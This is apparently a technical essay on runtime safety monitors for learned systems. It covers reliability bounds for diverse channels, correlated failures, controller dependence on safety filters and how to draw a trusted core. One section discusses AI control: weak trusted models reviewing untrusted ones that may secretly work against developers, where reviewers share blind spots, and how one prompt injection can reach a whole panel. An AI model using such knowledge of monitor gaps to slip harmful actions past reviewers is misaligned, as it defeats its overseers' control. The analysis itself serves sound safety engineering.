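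This takes the network's training out of the trusted core, just as a proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof. The monitor, the model of the satellite's motion and the fallback remain in the core. The theorem also requires every check to finish on time, which an average check time can't establish. Henzinger and colleagues add that the fallback may act too late if the satellite is already close to the edge of the certified region.

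### Measuring a learned monitor

Without a proof, designers can measure how often a learned monitor is right. Many such monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, as the familiarity check on the taxiing aircraft did. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) argues that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. The best image classifiers it cites mislabel about 9% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection, even though these resemble the training images. A perfect familiarity check would miss all of those errors. The paper recommends judging a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs.

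Different kinds of unfamiliar input also call for different responses. A second sensor may help if fog obscures a pedestrian, but it won't help if the classifier has no category for a dog crossing the road or was never trained on overturned trucks.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to estimate how far conditions had degraded a classifier of German speed-limit signs. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on clear images. The researchers measured its accuracy under 25 combinations of haze and blur, using five levels of each. Accuracy stayed above 70% in 15 combinations, which they labelled fit for normal driving. In seven it was between 40% and 70%, and the car would have to limit its speed. In the other three it was below 40%, and the car would have to stop driving itself. They then trained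 a second network, the monitor, to predict the label from the image alone, and it was right 92% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Three fifths of the images were labelled "normal", so a monitor that always output "normal" would have scored 60%. The researchers made 25 versions of each photograph and divided them at random between training and testing, so the monitor had probably trained on other versions of its test photographs. The label also describes the conditions, not whether the classifier read a particular sign correctly. Even when the monitor correctly reports normal conditions, the classifier may misread up to 30% of the signs.

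Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many errors are missed dangers and how many are false alarms. If the 8% error rate came entirely from false alarms, the monitor would flag about 13% of normal images. If it came entirely from missed dangers, the monitor would pass 20% of degraded images as normal. Vardal and colleagues note that the balance depends on the thresholds the designer sets, and that people may switch off a monitor that warns too often.

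These figures can change considerably when conditions differ. One of the competition's networks, trained on German road signs, was 96.5% accurate on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian ones and 81.5% on Chinese ones. The tests included only types of sign that were also in the German data, so the drop came from how the signs looked. A monitor that flagged 90% of this network's errors and 5% of its correct answers would miss about 36 errors and raise 482 false alarms on 10,000 German signs. On 10,000 Chinese signs, it would miss 185 errors and raise about 408 false alarms. Missed errors would grow fivefold even if the monitor worked as well as before, and it probably wouldn't, since the images would be unfamiliar to it too.

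### What "trusted" means in AI control

AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely from a capable model that may secretly be working against its developers. In this field, a model is trusted if its developers judge it too weak to form and carry out a hidden plan against them, and untrusted if they can't rule out such a plan. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a weaker trusted model monitors a stronger untrusted one and the most suspicious actions are audited or held for a decision.

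In computer security, "trusted" describes a component's role in a system, as "critical" does in safety engineering. In AI control, "trusted" describes the model itself, whatever its role. A small model that summarises football results may be trusted in the control sense even though no safety property depends on it. A very capable model that writes code nobody checks is untrusted in the control sense, but the company that runs the code still trusts it in the security sense. The reviewing model in a control system is trusted in both senses.

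The argument for using a weak reviewer runs as follows:

1. To let a harmful action through on purpose and avoid discovery, a reviewer would have to recognise its opportunity and hide its intentions during testing.
2. Tests indicate that this model lacks the ability to do so.
3. Any harmful action it approves is therefore an honest mistake.
4. Honest mistakes occur in tests as well as in use, so developers can measure how often the reviewer makes them.

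The fourth step is the main appeal, because a strong reviewer with hidden aims might do well in every test and still fail when it mattered, making its test results worthless. But the judgement in the second step may be wrong, because the tests may not have brought out the model's full ability.

Critics object that a weaker reviewer may miss what a stronger model does, because the weakness that rules out a hidden plan also limits what the reviewer can understand. Measuring the reviewer's mistakes doesn't fully solve this. Developers need examples of harmful work to test it on, and if people or weaker models wrote those examples, the reviewer may catch most of them and still miss a subtler flaw in the stronger model's code.

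Defenders can reply that checking is often easier than producing. This is true of a formal proof, but finding one deliberate flaw in a thousand lines of code may be as hard as writing them. The reply is more convincing for simple actions, such as opening a database to the public internet, where the reviewer has to recognise a known danger. In either case, calling a model "trusted" means only that people have judged it not to be deceiving anyone. Its coverage, the share of dangerous actions it stops in time, still needs separate evidence.

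### Errors that language models share

A model used as a reviewer can also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

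Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two models from different companies with no publicly known link gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, so the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they will make different errors.

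Some of the agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, or from questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Agreement caused by a mistake in the answer key isn't evidence about reviewers, but agreement on a tempting wrong answer is, because a reviewer needs to resist such answers.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, which marked an answer correct if it matched their own. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because they shared some of the judge's mistakes. It made stronger models look less accurate, because the judge marked them down on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak reviewer of a strong model may therefore block good work and still pass errors that both make.

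Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often the models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. It would be 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones that are certain of their answers. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

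Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

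They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If this continues, the mistakes of model reviewers will become more like those of the models they review, just as people come to depend on these reviewers more. The data come from multiple-choice questions, though, so they are weaker evidence of how models review code.

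### Panels of different reviewers

Designers can use several reviewers, but shared errors make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine model judges was 0.39, which made them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, and independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. They had a bias in common: just over half of the wrong answers on those items reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

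Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product information for online shops. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. With a correlation of 0.34, the formula for the equivalent number of votes never gives more than 1/0.34, or about 2.9, however many judges are added. The panel still did better than any single judge.

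He and Yu tested a panel of reviewers on the kind of decision that went wrong with the backups. The reviewers use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change. They can read information about the system but can't alter anything. A separate program carries out a change only after checking the reviewers' signed votes. On 500 scenarios, leaving out the ambiguous ones, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds to each decision.

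This is the best evidence here for using different reviewers, but He and Yu tested their own system on scenarios they chose. A panel with vetoes approves fewer unsafe changes partly because it approves fewer changes overall, so designers need to count the safe ones it blocks.

It is hard to predict which reviewers will differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For Claude and Gemini alone it was 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 other tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with each other. The two papers used different model versions and measures, but a designer who chose Claude and Gemini for their independence on those 62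 tasks could have been badly wrong to expect the same in forecasting.

Changing the prompt or the training run does not reliably make judges' errors independent either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained their shared errors. Designers therefore have to measure the overlap in errors on their own task, using changes they already know are harmful.

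A single prompt injection can also reach every reviewer on He and Yu's panel, however different the reviewers are, because they all have to read the proposed change and the evidence for it.

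## How faults in the learned part and the monitor combine

The argument for a small trusted core holds only if all four of its premises are true, and engineers are rarely certain of any of them. The lidar usually returns a pulse, the brakes usually grip, and the monitor's code probably has no serious fault. The planner also usually stops for the obstacle on its own. Engineers therefore have to estimate how likely the planner and the monitor are to fail on the same obstacle.

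It is tempting to multiply. If the planner ignores 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000, both should fail on 1 in a million. But this is right only if the failures are independent, and the errors of language models that review each other's work clearly are not. In general,

P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(monitor fails | planner fails)

where the last factor is the probability that the monitor misses an obstacle that the planner has ignored. Suppose that 1% of obstacles are in fog, that the planner and the monitor each miss a tenth of those, and that neither misses anything in clear air. Each then fails on 1 obstacle in 1,000. Even if their failures within the fog are unrelated, they both miss 1 in 100 of the foggy obstacles, which is 1 in 10,000 overall. Multiplying the two failure rates would have understated the danger a hundredfold.

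Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work on software written in several versions. Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that A and B fail in a particular situation, and p_A and p_B their averages over all situations. Then

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It can also be negative. If the planner failed only in fog and the monitor failed only with black cars in clear air, they would never fail together. But engineers rarely know the covariance, and they can't learn it by testing A and B separately.

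### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of the assumption that people who write programs separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor.

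Knight and Leveson accepted a student's program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99% of the tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

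Some pairs were much worse than this average suggests. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine 936 times. Multiplying their failure rates gives about 0.3 joint failures per million tests. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed, so it would have been useless as a backup.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a line, several students checked whether the angle at one of them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Some parts of the problem were probably just harder than others.

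The experiment covered a single problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs that failed on the same test had not necessarily made the same mistake. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently, though they may still be better than one.

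The question of whether program versions fail independently has come up again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. They can't assume that these programs fail independently either.

Engineers also cannot easily confirm by testing that the planner and the monitor fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment can justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. To confirm that both parts fail together on only 1 obstacle in a million, engineers would have to watch them meet several million obstacles. By then they would have measured the car's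 failure rate directly and would not need to estimate it by multiplying the failure rates of the two parts.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. Its designers had to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

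Littlewood and Rushby call such a system perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long people use it. Nobody can be sure that a system is perfect, but an engineer can give a probability. Let p_A be the probability that the complex part fails on a random demand. Let p_B now be the probability that the simple part is *imperfect*, which is different from the probability that it fails on a given demand. The derivation is short:

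1. The whole system fails on a demand only if both parts fail.
2. A perfect part never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex part fails and the simple part is imperfect.
3. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect simple part fails every time the complex part does.
4. The simple part has the same design on every demand. If p_A is known, learning that this design has a fault doesn't change the probability that the complex part will fail on the next demand.

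Therefore

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B ∎

If the complex part fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the simple part has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

Only the fourth step fails for two ordinary failure rates. Fog can make a planner and a monitor miss the same obstacle, but it can't put a fault into code that has already been written. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing one ball from each of two urns. One urn contains a ball for every demand the system might meet, black if the complex part fails on that demand. The other contains a ball for every program the developers might have written for the simple part, black if that program is faulty. The draw from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other.

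The same reasoning applies to a car, because either the planner or the monitor can stop it for an obstacle. But the figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two cases. There is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and the car never fails in this way, and a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect and the car may fail on 1 obstacle in 1,000. Every car in a fleet runs the same monitor, so the 1% chance applies to the whole fleet at once rather than to each car separately. If the monitor is imperfect, the whole fleet may fail 100 times as often as the average figure.

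### Judging the two numbers

The bound assumes known values for p_A and p_B. In practice people estimate them, and the two estimates may depend on each other. If the planner does badly in tests, an assessor may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements. The monitor's developers may have worked from the same requirements, so the assessor may also become less confident in the monitor.

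This dependence can make the product too low. Suppose the assessor thinks the requirements are equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001. If they are poor, p_A is 0.0019 and p_B is 0.019. The averages are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, as before, and their product is 1 in 100,000. But the average of the two products is about 1.8 in 100,000, nearly twice as high.

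Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting all such shared doubts into a third number, C, the probability that a common fault defeats both parts. The bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They consider 1 in 100,000 a cautious value for C, partly because British nuclear assessors already use that limit for common causes. With the other two numbers unchanged, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving either part can't bring the total below C. Even if p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, making their product 1 in 100 million, the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000.

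An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how a monitor can share a fault with the system it monitors. Two of the aircraft's engines stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that the aircraft had selected as the healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The condition made the monitor depend on the same mistaken judgement of the computers' health as the system it was monitoring.

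Another approach avoids C by working with confidence levels. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. Littlewood and Rushby call this "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule holds however the two estimates depend on each other, but a 15% doubt is large for a system that could kill people.

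The probability of imperfection is also hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for a simple program with a formal proof and thorough testing, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of judging such numbers. A single failure in the final tests shows that the program is imperfect, which raises the probability to 1.

Tests without a failure are less conclusive. Zhao and colleagues point out that a program may pass a great many tests because it is perfect, or because it has a fault that almost never matters. In the worst case that their method allows, even an infinite number of successful tests would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore relax the requirement. They call a program quasi-perfect if it fails on fewer than a tiny fraction ε of demands, and derive the bound

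P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the probability that the program is not even quasi-perfect. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. With ε at about 1 in 10,000, it would have a 99% chance of never failing in that time. But with p_A and p_B at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the bound would then be about 11 in 100,000, most of it from ε. To get back to roughly 1 in 100,000, ε would have to be about 1 in a million. A monitor in a large fleet of cars will meet far more than 100 obstacles, so it needs a much smaller ε than the reactor system before anyone can treat it as practically perfect.

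### The risk that a monitor adds

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong, and needless braking can injure people. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give a monitor two probabilities of imperfection, the probability p₁ that it can miss a real failure and the probability p₂ that it can raise a false alarm. A monitor that never brakes has a p₂ of zero but gives no protection.

For a system that runs continuously, they bound the total risk per hour by

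c₁(M₁ + f × p₁) + c₂(M₂ + g × p₂)

Here f is the learned part's failure rate, and g is the monitor's false alarm rate, if it can raise false alarms. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed failures and false alarms caused by equipment the monitor shares with the learned part, such as a sensor. The losses from a missed failure and a false alarm are c₁ and c₂.

A p₁ of 1 in 1,000 already gives a large benefit, because it multiplies a failure rate that should itself be low. False alarms can occur even when the learned part is working correctly, so only the quality of the monitor limits them. If false alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby think p₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million. If tests show that g is small, a p₂ of about 1 in 1,000 may be enough.

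Both probabilities describe whether the monitor applies its rule correctly, but the rule itself may be wrong. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers of a monitor had considered such a rate impossible, so the monitor treated the roll data as a sign of a faulty connection and triggered a reset. Because the monitor worked as intended, a proof of its code would not have prevented the reset.

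A rule of this kind identifies danger better in some situations than in others, so engineers have to measure how often it is right. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for such a rule.

### Incomplete coverage

A car's monitor usually has this problem too. If engineers already know that it misses some obstacles, it is certainly imperfect, and p_B is 1. The bound is then p_A, the failure rate of the planner alone, so the monitor does not lower it. The bound can still apply to a narrower property. For instance, a lidar monitor might be possibly perfect for upright, stationary obstacles above a certain height, but the engineer can't then use the result for pedestrians.

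For everything else, engineers need the monitor's coverage, the share of the planner's dangerous actions that it stops in time. If the planner creates h hazards per hour and the coverage is c,

crashes per hour = h × (1 − c)

Measuring the planner's hazard rate separately from the fraction of hazards the monitor stops would save much testing. Suppose a planner creates one hazard in 1,000 hours and the monitor stops 99% of them, so that the car crashes once in 100,000 hours. Engineers would need about a million hours of driving to observe ten crashes. They could instead observe ten hazards in 10,000 hours of driving, and stage about 1,000 hazards in a simulator to observe the monitor miss ten. After retraining the planner, they would measure its hazard rate again but reuse the monitor's figure, since the monitor has not changed.

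But coverage also depends on the planner, which determines which hazards reach the monitor. A monitor might stop 90% of type X hazards, such as cars that brake suddenly ahead, but only 10% of type Y hazards, such as pedestrians who step out from behind a van. The table shows what can happen when engineers retrain the planner without changing the monitor.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
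|---|---|---|
| Hazards of type X | 100 | 10 |
| Crashes from type X | 10 | 1 |
| Hazards of type Y | 10 | 25 |
| Crashes from type Y | 9 | 22.5 |
| All hazards | 110 | 35 |
| All crashes | 19 | 23.5 |
| Coverage | 83% | 33% |

The planner now creates less than a third as many hazards, yet the car crashes more often. An engineer who kept the old coverage figure would expect about 6 crashes instead of 23.5.

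Lower coverage is not always a bad sign. If hazards of type Y had stayed at 10, coverage would still have fallen, to 50%, but crashes would also have fallen, from 19 to 10. As long as the monitor's success rate within each type stays the same, retraining can increase crashes only if at least one type of hazard becomes more common. Engineers could therefore count hazards by type to detect such increases, although they may not know in advance which types matter.

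### A driving experiment with five stages of training

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network drove the car. The monitor contained no learned part. It tracked objects ahead and estimated their speed with a simulated lidar that the network did not use, and it braked if the car was close to being unable to stop in time.

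Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of its training. They planned 150 trips through the simulated town, each from a different starting point, and ran each trip in four traffic settings with four random seeds, for a total of 2,400 scenarios per stage. The default setting had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers recorded what it did, then replayed the same trip with the monitor. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because a false alarm earlier in the trip could have slowed the car and prevented the hazard from arising. Coverage was the share of those crashes that the monitor prevented.

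| Stage of training | Crashes per km without the monitor, default traffic | Coverage, default traffic | Crashes per km with the monitor, default traffic | Crashes per km with the monitor, average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

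From the second stage to the fifth, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42% in default traffic, but coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. Averaged over the four settings, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. The increase was largest with twice as many vehicles, where the fifth network crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor but 18% more often with it. Someone who assumed that coverage would stay at its second-stage level would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth network, 39% too few.

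The monitor reduced crashes at every stage, and the car was safer at the fifth stage than at the first. In default traffic, the crash rate with the monitor rose only from 0.120 at the second stage to 0.125 at the fifth. Each stage had 600 trips in that setting, with at most one crash per trip, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The fall in coverage was much larger and appeared in all four settings.

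Terrosi and colleagues think the better network had learned to avoid the hazards the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were difficult for the monitor. This is plausible, but they did not sort the crashes by type. The better network may also have learned to drive faster, which would have left the monitor less room to brake.

The researchers acknowledge the experiment's limits. Their car was "immature" and crashed far more often than any real one, which let them count many crashes but makes the numbers a poor guide to real vehicles. They used a single training history, ignored how serious each crash was, and set up the replay so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. The results don't establish whether such surprises are common or rare in real cars, but they show that a safety argument can't assume such surprises won't happen. The researchers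 conclude that engineers have to assess the learned part and the monitor together after every change to the learned part, which takes much more work than assessing them separately.

They also called for repeated training runs, better-trained networks and simulations in which the monitor can cause crashes. Nobody seems to have published a replication since, so the evidence that retraining can make a monitored car less safe still comes from one primitive simulated car.

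### Training with the safety filter switched on

In that experiment, the network never learned from the monitor's interventions. Many researchers instead train the controller with a safety filter already in place, so that it can learn by trial and error without breaking anything. The controller then never experiences the consequences of its unsafe actions and may come to depend on the filter.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers with and without filters on three simulated tasks, then tested them with the filter on and off. In one task, a spacecraft had to reach another at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the two got closer.

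In the two-dimensional version of this task, one group of controllers trained with a filter docked successfully in 92% of tests with the filter on but 34% with it off. Adding a small penalty for each intervention during training narrowed the gap to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, controllers trained with the penalty did about equally well with the filter and without it, at 89% and 92%. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, the controllers showed no dependence on the filter in the corresponding tests.

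Hamilton and colleagues used ten random seeds for each training arrangement and found that some controllers became dependent while others trained under the same arrangement did not. An engineer therefore can't rule out dependence in one controller by testing another that was trained the same way.

The size of the penalty matters too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250 for staying on the path. The penalty grew with the size of the filter's correction, and they multiplied it by a weight.

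| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty, the drone could hardly fly the path without its filter. With a penalty weight of 10, its average score was the same with or without the filter, but the score measures only how closely the drone followed the path. With the filter on, every controller stayed within the limits on position, speed and angle. Without it, they all broke at least one of these limits, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations.

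Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't consider a controller's dependence on the filter a problem as long as the filter stays on, and training with it has clear benefits. A controller trained without the filter may keep trying actions that the filter blocks, which makes the drone jerk back and forth. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the score by up to 20% over a controller trained with neither a filter nor a penalty.

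More recent work mostly keeps the filter during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes training a controller behind a filter and then using the same filter in operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this match between training and operation critical, because the controller learns to work with the filter and avoid needless corrections. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a controller trained without the filter's effects scored lower and was slightly less safe. The researchers suspect that such a controller proposes more unsafe actions, which makes it harder to train a good filter.

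In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) try to train a controller that no longer needs the filter. They filter its actions during training and reward it for proposing safe ones. They report that a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. This is evidence that a controller need not depend on the filter, and removing the filter saves computing time on the robot. But safety then depends on the learned controller, which becomes part of the trusted core. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends using information from the filter in training if the controller is to propose safe actions by itself.

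Dependence also affects the Littlewood–Rushby bound. Suppose a controller alone fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the filter has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The bound is then 1 in 100,000. If training with the filter leaves the controller proposing an unsafe action on half of all demands, the bound rises to 1 in 200. Tests with the filter on might show no difference, because a working filter hides the controller's mistakes. To measure p_A, the controller's own failure rate, engineers have to test it without the filter, which they can do safely in a simulator.

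Penalizing the controller for interventions reduces this risk but may make another one worse. The controller learns to avoid actions that the filter detects, but receives no penalty for those it misses. In the example with two types of hazard, this training would discourage type X far more than type Y, so coverage could fall while the controller appeared to need less help. The drone experiment could not reveal this effect because its filter prevented every violation in the tests. Terrosi and colleagues raised the same possibility for cars, asking whether training a network on its monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further.

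## Choosing where the boundary goes

After retraining a planner, an engineer has to know which of the earlier evidence still holds. That depends on which parts the safety argument relies on, and engineers have some choice about this. The argument for the same car can rely on a simple emergency brake, a learned detector or the whole driving model. Each choice supports a different safety claim and needs different evidence.

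### A procedure

Engineers can find the trusted core for a property in five steps:

1. State the property and the conditions in which it should hold, such as a range of speeds and weather.
2. For each part, imagine that it does the worst thing it is physically able to do, while every part already outside the core does the same. If the property could then break, put the part in the core.
3. Follow every input of the core's parts back to its source, and ask the same question about whatever supplies it.
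4. For each learned part now in the core, decide whether to replace it, check its outputs, bound its error or weaken the property.
5. Repeat the procedure after every change to the system.

The parts outside the core have to misbehave together because testing them one at a time gives the wrong answer. Suppose that the planner and the monitor can each stop the car for a lorry. If only one of them fails, the other prevents the collision, so both seem to be outside the core. If both fail, the car crashes. Let N be the set of all parts and C a proposed core. C is sufficient for the property P if, as long as the parts in C work as specified,

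P(b) holds for every b ∈ B(N \ C)

where B(N \ C) contains everything that the parts outside C could do together. For this car, the monitor, its radar and the brakes form a sufficient core. If the monitor can do nothing except brake, the planner, its cameras and the brakes form another. Neither set stays sufficient if it loses a member. Reliability engineers call these minimal path sets. The engineer can choose between them, and should prefer the one with the better evidence, which is usually but not always the smaller one. The brakes are in both sets, so the engineer can't avoid trusting them.

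Some inputs are numbers that an engineer entered. The threshold of 23.3 m at 15 m/s assumed that the planner can't accelerate harder than 3 m/s². If the motor can't exceed that limit, the planner stays outside the core. But if 3 m/s² is only the hardest acceleration that the old planner used, the monitor depends on how the planner behaves. If a retrained planner accelerates at 6 m/s² when the gap is 23.4 m, the car is 20.3 m from the obstacle and travelling at 16.2 m/s by the monitor's next decision. The car then brakes but still hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s, although nobody has changed the monitor.

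Other inputs, such as maps and software updates, come from outside the car. Anyone who can send the car an update can replace the monitor, so the company's update server may be in the core. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists "What is the system?" first among its four key questions about AI systems. The search can stop at an input that the core checks completely, or at one whose correctness the engineer states as an assumption.

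Engineers can easily place a part outside the core by mistake, so they should look for reasons to doubt each placement. In the templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for safety arguments about autonomous systems, engineers record these reasons as defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, the retrained planner's stronger acceleration would rebut the claim that the planner can't cause a collision. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. Discovering that nobody had measured the motor's limit would undercut the same claim about the planner.

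The choices in step 4 suit different parts. Engineers can replace a learned part when the property needs little information, as the geometric lidar algorithm did for avoiding obstacles. Checking works when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find, as with proofs. It doesn't help with a detector that reports an empty road, because the checker would have to look for obstacles itself. Bounding the detector's error leaves it in the core but gives engineers a number to test. They can also weaken the property, for example by limiting it to stopped vehicles or lower speeds, or by allowing a low probability of failure.

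### Three boundaries for one car

An example is a car with a learned planner and a learned detector. It brakes at 6 m/s², its core decides every 0.2 s, and its motor accelerates it at no more than 3 m/s².

The smallest of the three cores is an emergency brake with its own radar. A short program compares the distance the radar measures to the vehicle ahead with the distance the car needs to stop. If the radar reliably detects a vehicle from 40 m away, the braking formula allows speeds up to about 20 m/s, or 72 km/h.

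A core that controls only the brakes can't guarantee that the car won't hit a stopped vehicle, whatever the planner does, because the planner could swerve into a parked lorry 2 m to the side, where braking can't help. The core could control the steering as well, but it would then need to detect what is on every side of the car. Alternatively, the guarantee could cover only a stopped vehicle that has been straight ahead since it was 40 m away. Engineers can lose even this guarantee by tuning the brake badly. Radar has trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a metal sign above the road, so they may be tempted to reduce false alarms by making the program ignore stationary objects.

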